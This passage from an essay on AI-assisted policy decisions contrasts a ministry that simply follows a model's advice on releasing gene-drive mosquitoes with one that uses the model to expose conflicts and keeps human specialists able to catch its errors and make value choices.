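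People can partly check an AI's design by experiment, even if they don't understand it. If an AI designs a chip or a protein, engineers and biologists can make it and see whether it works. But they can't test a self-spreading gene drive this way before its release.

### Recovered judgement or surrendered judgement

People can rely on AI to integrate knowledge and still exercise judgement, as a patient can when trusting a cardiologist, provided they could find out that the system was wrong in time to act on it. Suppose one ministry gives its three reports to a model, asks whether to release the mosquitoes and does what it says. Another asks the model where the reports conflict, sends those questions to the specialists, tests how the recommendation changes with the estimates, and publishes the reasoning before it decides. If the model has made a mistake, the first ministry will probably discover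 it only after releasing the mosquitoes, whereas the second has given dozens of people a chance to notice it beforehand.

The first ministry has handed over its judgement, while the second judges better than it could have without AI. But the second ministry's approach is slower, and it may become hard to defend as models improve. Suppose a model is right about such releases 90% of the time and the specialists 83%. Officials who cannot tell which cases the model gets wrong would make fewer mistakes by always following it. That would be a good reason to hand over the factual part of the decision.

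A model's record of accuracy gives officials no similar reason to let it choose between a healthier wetland and fewer deaths from malaria, because that choice has no agreed answer. They can make the choice themselves only if the model reports the likely effects separately from its recommendation. They also need to keep some specialists working on cases without the model, because officials who only approve its answers could not tell if its accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.
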